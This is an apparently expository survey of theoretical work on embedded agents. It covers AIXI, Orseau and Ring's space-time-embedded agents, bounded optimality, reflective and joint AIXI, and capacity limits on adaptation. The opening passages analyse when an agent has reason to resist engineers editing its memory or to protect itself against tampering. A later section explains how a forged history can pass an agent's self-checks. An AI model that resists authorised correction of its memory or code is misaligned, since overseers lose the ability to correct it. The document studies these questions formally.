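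The same difference applies to the agent's predictive model. An agent that rewards itself according to its beliefs may have reason to preserve its model if it anticipates changes to it, but not if it plans as though no change will affect its later choices. These results assume that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning, a common learning method that values an action by assuming the best possible choice at the next step, may naturally ignore future changes. Some variants of SARSA, another common method, which uses the choice the agent actually makes next, may naturally anticipate them.

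An agent could ignore future changes to its record in the same way, and AIXI already does, since it plans as if it will remember everything. It therefore has no reason to resist an engineer who edits its memory, but also no reason to make backups, check for tampering or leave itself notes. In the corridor, an agent that wrongly assumes it will remember the sign does not chalk the floor, so it earns 1/2 instead of 1.

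As a compromise, an agent could plan for accidents and attacks but ignore the possibility of authorised edits. It would need a reliable way to recognise authorisation, such as a secret key in trusted memory. An intruder who obtained the key could edit the agent's memory without resistance.

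## What changes when the whole agent is part of its environment?

In the models discussed so far, the environment could change an agent's memory but not its program or the machine running it. Orseau and Ring remove both restrictions in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They first limit the agent's time and space, then move its code and memory into the environment, and finally let the environment run the code. Leuenberger describes the result as a response to AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, including that the agent has perfect memory and enormous computing resources and cannot modify itself.

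### The best program for a given machine

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but a machine that tried to run it would compute forever and never act. In 1995 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, which a program meets if it is the best one that a given machine can run. At each step the machine runs the program for a fixed time. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program continues in the next step. A program's value is its average utility over a set of environments, weighted by their probabilities.

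Suppose an agent has three steps to choose between two exits, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and waiting earns nothing. A program that works out the right exit in five steps earns 0. A rule of thumb that answers in one step and is right 80 percent of the time earns 0.8 on average, so it is the better program for this machine. The designer compares the programs before the agent starts, so the comparison uses none of the agent's time, whereas AIXItl has to compare its candidate programs at every step.

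Orseau and Ring combine this standard with the universal prior and let the program rewrite itself. At each step, the current program receives only the latest observation, and outputs an action and the program that will run next. The agent can therefore remember an observation only by writing it into its next program. In the corridor, an agent that reads "left" could choose a next program that turns left at the junction. Each program has a fixed amount of computing time, and its code and memory must together fit in l bits, so a longer planning routine leaves less room for memories. The best agent of this kind is an ordinary program that fits on the machine, but no program can find it in general.

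### Code within the environment's reach

Orseau and Ring then let the agent only propose its next program. The environment reads the proposal and outputs the program the agent will run. They call this agent space-embedded. A harmless environment returns the proposal with the new observation added, while others may change a line, install a different agent or return an empty program. The model no longer needs separate actions and observations, because the environment can read and write every part of the agent. They set aside the limits on time and space for now, so a machine with unlimited computing power outside the environment still runs the code.

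A space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to itself, such as engineers giving it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI can't, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Outsiders could submit new code to a Gödel machine with such a proof, but this allows only for changes that the machine accepts.

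### An environment in which a given agent always fails

Orseau and Ring give a short proof that, if the environment can read the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent does at least as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment.

For any agent with initial program π, one can build an environment whose own program contains a copy of π. At step 1, the environment compares the agent's code with the copy and stores the result. It then gives a reward of 0 at every step if they matched and 1 at every step if they differed, whatever the agent does later. In this environment, π has a lower average reward than every other agent. Since such an environment can be built for any π, no agent is best in every environment.

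This environment compares code and ignores actions, so acting at random doesn't help here, although it did in the environment that defeats every deterministic agent. Because the environment never has to predict π, the proof covers agents whose choices no program can compute, as long as their code is finite. An agent that differs from π only in an unused line behaves identically but gets the full reward.

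Even when environments can't read an agent's code, no deterministic agent can do best in all of them. For example, the first turn might fix the reward forever at 1 or 0, with the rewards swapped in a mirror-image version of the environment. Every deterministic agent takes the wrong turn in one of the two versions. An agent that knew which version it was in would take the correct turn, but in the code-reading environment, π gets no reward even if it knows which environment it is in.

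The result doesn't make all agents equally good. Orseau and Ring's definition maximises an agent's weighted average over all environments, and an environment that contains π is at least about as complex as π. If the shortest description of π takes 1,000 bits, that environment's weight is at most a constant multiple of 2^(−1,000), so it hardly affects π's average.

### Why a forged past can pass every check

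The self-consistency test compares recorded actions with the agent's policy, so even a legitimate upgrade can cause false alarms. A hostile environment can cause a worse failure by supplying both the record and the policy that the agent checks it against. This argument follows from Orseau and Ring's model, though it does not appear in their paper.

In the three-step game, the test detected the change from a 1 to a 0 because the record showed the agent going right after two 0s, when its policy was to go left. An environment that controls the code can add one exception to the policy, "after two 0s, go right". The agent then recalculates what it would have done, gets "right" and accepts the altered record.

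The same method works for a record of any length. The environment writes the recorded actions into the agent's program as a list of exceptions and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so the agent keeps its goals and acts as before in every new situation. When the environment replaces the record, it also replaces the list. Even the knowledge-seeking agent loses the protection that unpredictability seemed to give it, because the environment can now determine what that agent would have done.

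A cleverer test wouldn't solve the problem, because any test is part of the program and its result depends only on what the program contains. If the program accepts a true record after one history, the environment can write the same contents into the program after a different history, and the program will accept the same record. A fingerprint of the code, stored in trusted memory, could reveal the change, but a space-embedded agent has no trusted memory, and the routine that compares fingerprints would also need protection.

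### When the environment runs the agent

A space-embedded agent still runs on a machine outside its environment, so it can have more computing power than the environment does. Orseau and Ring therefore remove the outside machine and let the environment run the agent, which they call space-time-embedded. They picture the environment as a computer with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment uses this tape like the rest of its working memory. The environment also determines how fast the agent can think, so the definition needs no separate time limit.

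The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most l bits, with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is everything in the agent's part of the environment at step t, including its code, its memories and any unfinished calculations. The sum runs over all possible contents πₜ, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ from the earlier contents. The utility u depends on the sequence of contents so far, and γₜ is again the horizon function.

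Unlike AIXI's equation, this one contains no maximum over later actions. The designer maximises once, over the initial program π₁, because the environment computes everything the agent does afterwards. The modification-aware agent also maximises only once, but its policy continues to apply, whereas π₁ is just a starting state. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, make genuine choices, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

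The limit l is the maximum number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the initial program, π₁, and the agent may later grow as large as the environment allows. The utility function is the designer's standard for judging programs, and the agent does not need to represent it.

### An agent with a heart

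Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial program is a square of l cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. Part of the square contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 while this pattern survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

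As an invented example, suppose gliders destroy an unshielded heart with probability 0.1 per step and a shielded one with probability 0.01. A small program might contain instructions for building the shield in 20 steps. The table gives the average number of steps the heart survives.

| Initial program | Space needed | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Heart alone | Least | 9 |
| Heart and instructions for a shield | More | 20 |
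| Heart and finished shield | Most | 99 |

If the finished shield doesn't fit into l cells, the designer does best to include instructions for building it. Orseau and Ring expect that, with enough space, the best program will learn about its surroundings and react intelligently to gliders.

A glider can also hit the cells that store what the agent has learned, or those that carry out its calculations. Memory loss, faulty code and death are then all changes to cells, and the same equation covers them. But it becomes unclear which cells belong to the agent. The heart may drift away from the original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear. Orseau and Ring treat πₜ as a window that the designer uses to judge the outcome, and it could show the whole grid. They say their framework makes it possible to discuss formally where an agent ends and what it means for one to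 die.

### What the equation leaves out

A designer needs ρ to evaluate even one program, but the definition gives no method for finding it. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior adjusted for everything people know about the world, or an accurate model of the world if available. They concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Knowing the laws of the world would not be enough. In the Game of Life, for example, the rules are simple, and a designer can estimate the discounted utility of any finite starting pattern by simulating it for long enough. But the designer would still need a probability for each arrangement of the surrounding cells.

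Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agency, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. Nobody can solve the equation for either this model or AIXI, but AIXI's framework has still led to theorems about how quickly an agent's predictions improve. Those theorems depend on a lasting record and a fixed way of learning from it, and Orseau and Ring's model guarantees neither. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that their model might be a step backward for designers of specialised AI, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations that makes an agent's behaviour easier to reason about.

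### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard keeps actions, observations and a history but makes everything finite. According to the physics he cites, the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, so he considers only programs with finite memory and histories of limited length. One can then decide in principle whether any such program halts. He acknowledges that inaccurate models and a lack of memory and speed are more serious problems for an agent.

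An agent with limited resources also has trouble judging whether it should acquire more. To predict what it would do with a larger computer, it would have to carry out the larger computer's calculations on the smaller one. Hibbard's agent instead learns from how well its past actions turned out. Let u(hⱼ) be the utility at step j, and γ a discount factor below 1. At step t, the agent gives its action at step i the value

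[ u(hᵢ) + γ · u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i) · u(hₜ) ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

If γ is 0.5 and the utilities since the action are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is 0.875, so the value is about 0.69. The division makes values based on a few steps comparable with those based on many.

The agent adds these values to its record as if they were observations. It then looks for the program that best explains the expanded record, favoring short programs, and uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action. If its results improved whenever it gained memory, it can learn to expect that more memory will improve them again. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from the number of moves it looks ahead, without building the stronger program first. The agent doesn't plan beyond its next action, so it needn't assume that its later self will resemble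 its present one. However, it has little basis for predicting the value of a kind of upgrade it has never tried.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds that the self-modelling framework can help an agent avoid being predicted by others. That could make its past harder to forge, since a forger without access to its code has to work out how it would have acted. But the framework was built to handle limited resources and doesn't address corrupted memory. The agent treats its record as true, so it learns the wrong values if the recorded utilities are falsified. It can learn that memory damage is harmful only if some of that damage leaves a trace in the record.

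### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that is part of its world should be able to consider theories of the world that include itself. AIXI can't, because it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable. For the same reason, it can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives some weight to the agent's actual environment. Without a grain of truth, the usual proof that a Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate doesn't apply.

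Reflective AIXI solves this problem by letting candidate environments consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. One version of the oracle is the limit of a computable series of guesses, so a program could approximate the agent ever more closely. But the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the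 agent would treat improvements to itself.

Self-AIXI keeps its theories about its own policy separate from those about its environment. It picks the best next action, assuming that it will then act as its self-model predicts. Its behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain conditions, one of which is that its actual policy is among those it considers. The original paper left open how to ensure this, and later work used reflective oracles to do it.

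Wyeth and Hutter analyse joint AIXI in detail. Because it uses one distribution for both actions and observations, its own actions become evidence. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely, one where it goes left 90 percent of the time and one where it goes left 10 percent of the time. Going left raises its credence in the first world to 0.9, before it sees any response. AIXI's credences would stay the same. Joint AIXI takes this evidence into account when it compares actions, so it follows a form of evidential decision theory.

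This makes some simple worlds harder to learn. One example is an environment that always returns the agent's latest action as its observation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the correct observation repeatedly falls clearly short of 1. AIXI's own distribution converges to the rule for any sequence of actions, because it gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight.

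Only a sequence of actions that no program can generate can mislead joint AIXI in this way, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose such actions itself. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, because some programs print nothing further. Dividing these probabilities by their total partly solves the problem, because the agent then learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and joint AIXI all rely on a complete history and unlimited computing power, so the results about them don't cover corrupted memory or limited capacity.

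### Worlds that contain similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses one distribution for actions and observations. The paper chooses a class of possible universes that includes universes containing the agents it describes, so these agents have a grain of truth and their predictions become accurate. To do this, it uses either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs it predicts can consult.

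A universal prior over whole universes provably always links an agent to its surroundings. As a rough illustration, describing two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one such program takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives a world that contains the agent and its copy about 2^1,000 times the weight it would have if the two were independent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so prefer to cooperate.

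The link can also trap the agent. It may believe that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, so it never departs and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make exactly that policy seem best. AIXI can hold equally damaging beliefs about what its actions would cause, but this agent may avoid an action just because it would be evidence of low rewards, even if it expects the action to cause nothing bad.

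The theory of Meulemans and colleagues does not cover agents with damaged memory, because its agents condition on the whole history and the researchers explicitly set aside cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the policy. It doesn't cover limited capacity either, since its ideal agents are incomputable. They list safe self-modification as an open problem.

### How capacity limits adaptation

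Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study an agent that is a finite machine occupying part of an unbounded world such as the Game of Life. However large its designers make it, the agent has finitely many internal states, so there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

They measure how well such an agent can keep adapting by its interactivity,

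K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

where behaviour means the agent's inputs and outputs, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from experience.

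Their main theorem puts the highest interactivity an agent of capacity C can reach between αC and C, up to constants, for some α below 1. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store past inputs and outputs, and the rest to search through possible futures for a smaller machine. For the upper bound, they argue that an agent can't generate behaviour more complex than its capacity.

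The upper bound works only if the agent generates all of its behaviour, but the definition also counts inputs from the environment. In a counterexample that is not in their paper, an environment shows a million random bits and then repeats them, while the agent copies each bit to its output. Describing the second million bits takes about a million bits from scratch, but almost none given the first million. The agent therefore has an interactivity of about a million bits without having stored anything, since the information is stored in the environment, as it was in the chalk marks in the corridor.

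No program can compute K in general, so in their experiments Lewandowski and colleagues compare the prediction errors of a predictor that stops learning now with those of one that continues. An agent whose predictor never changes scores exactly zero, so the measure itself partly guarantees their second theorem, that an agent does worse if it stops learning. Their argument about the policy is more substantive. If the policy stops changing, a predictor can eventually learn it, and further learning brings no advantage.

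In the experiments, the agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, so the counterexample doesn't apply. Policy networks made only of linear layers maintained their interactivity by producing a changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow this wave for a short time, but only one that kept learning could follow it for longer. Networks with ReLU units, which are nonlinear and turn negative inputs into zero, failed to produce a predictable pattern, and their scores collapsed. The linear networks did slightly better when made wider and much better when made deeper. The ReLU networks' failure is weak evidence about capacity, because it may reflect how hard they are to train. Lewandowski and colleagues connect it with an apparent loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn.

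Neither the theorems nor the experiments deal with corrupted memory. The environment can change the internal state only through the agent's inputs, and the rule for updating that state stays the same. A glider that reached this agent would count as an observation and could not damage the rule that determines what the agent remembers.
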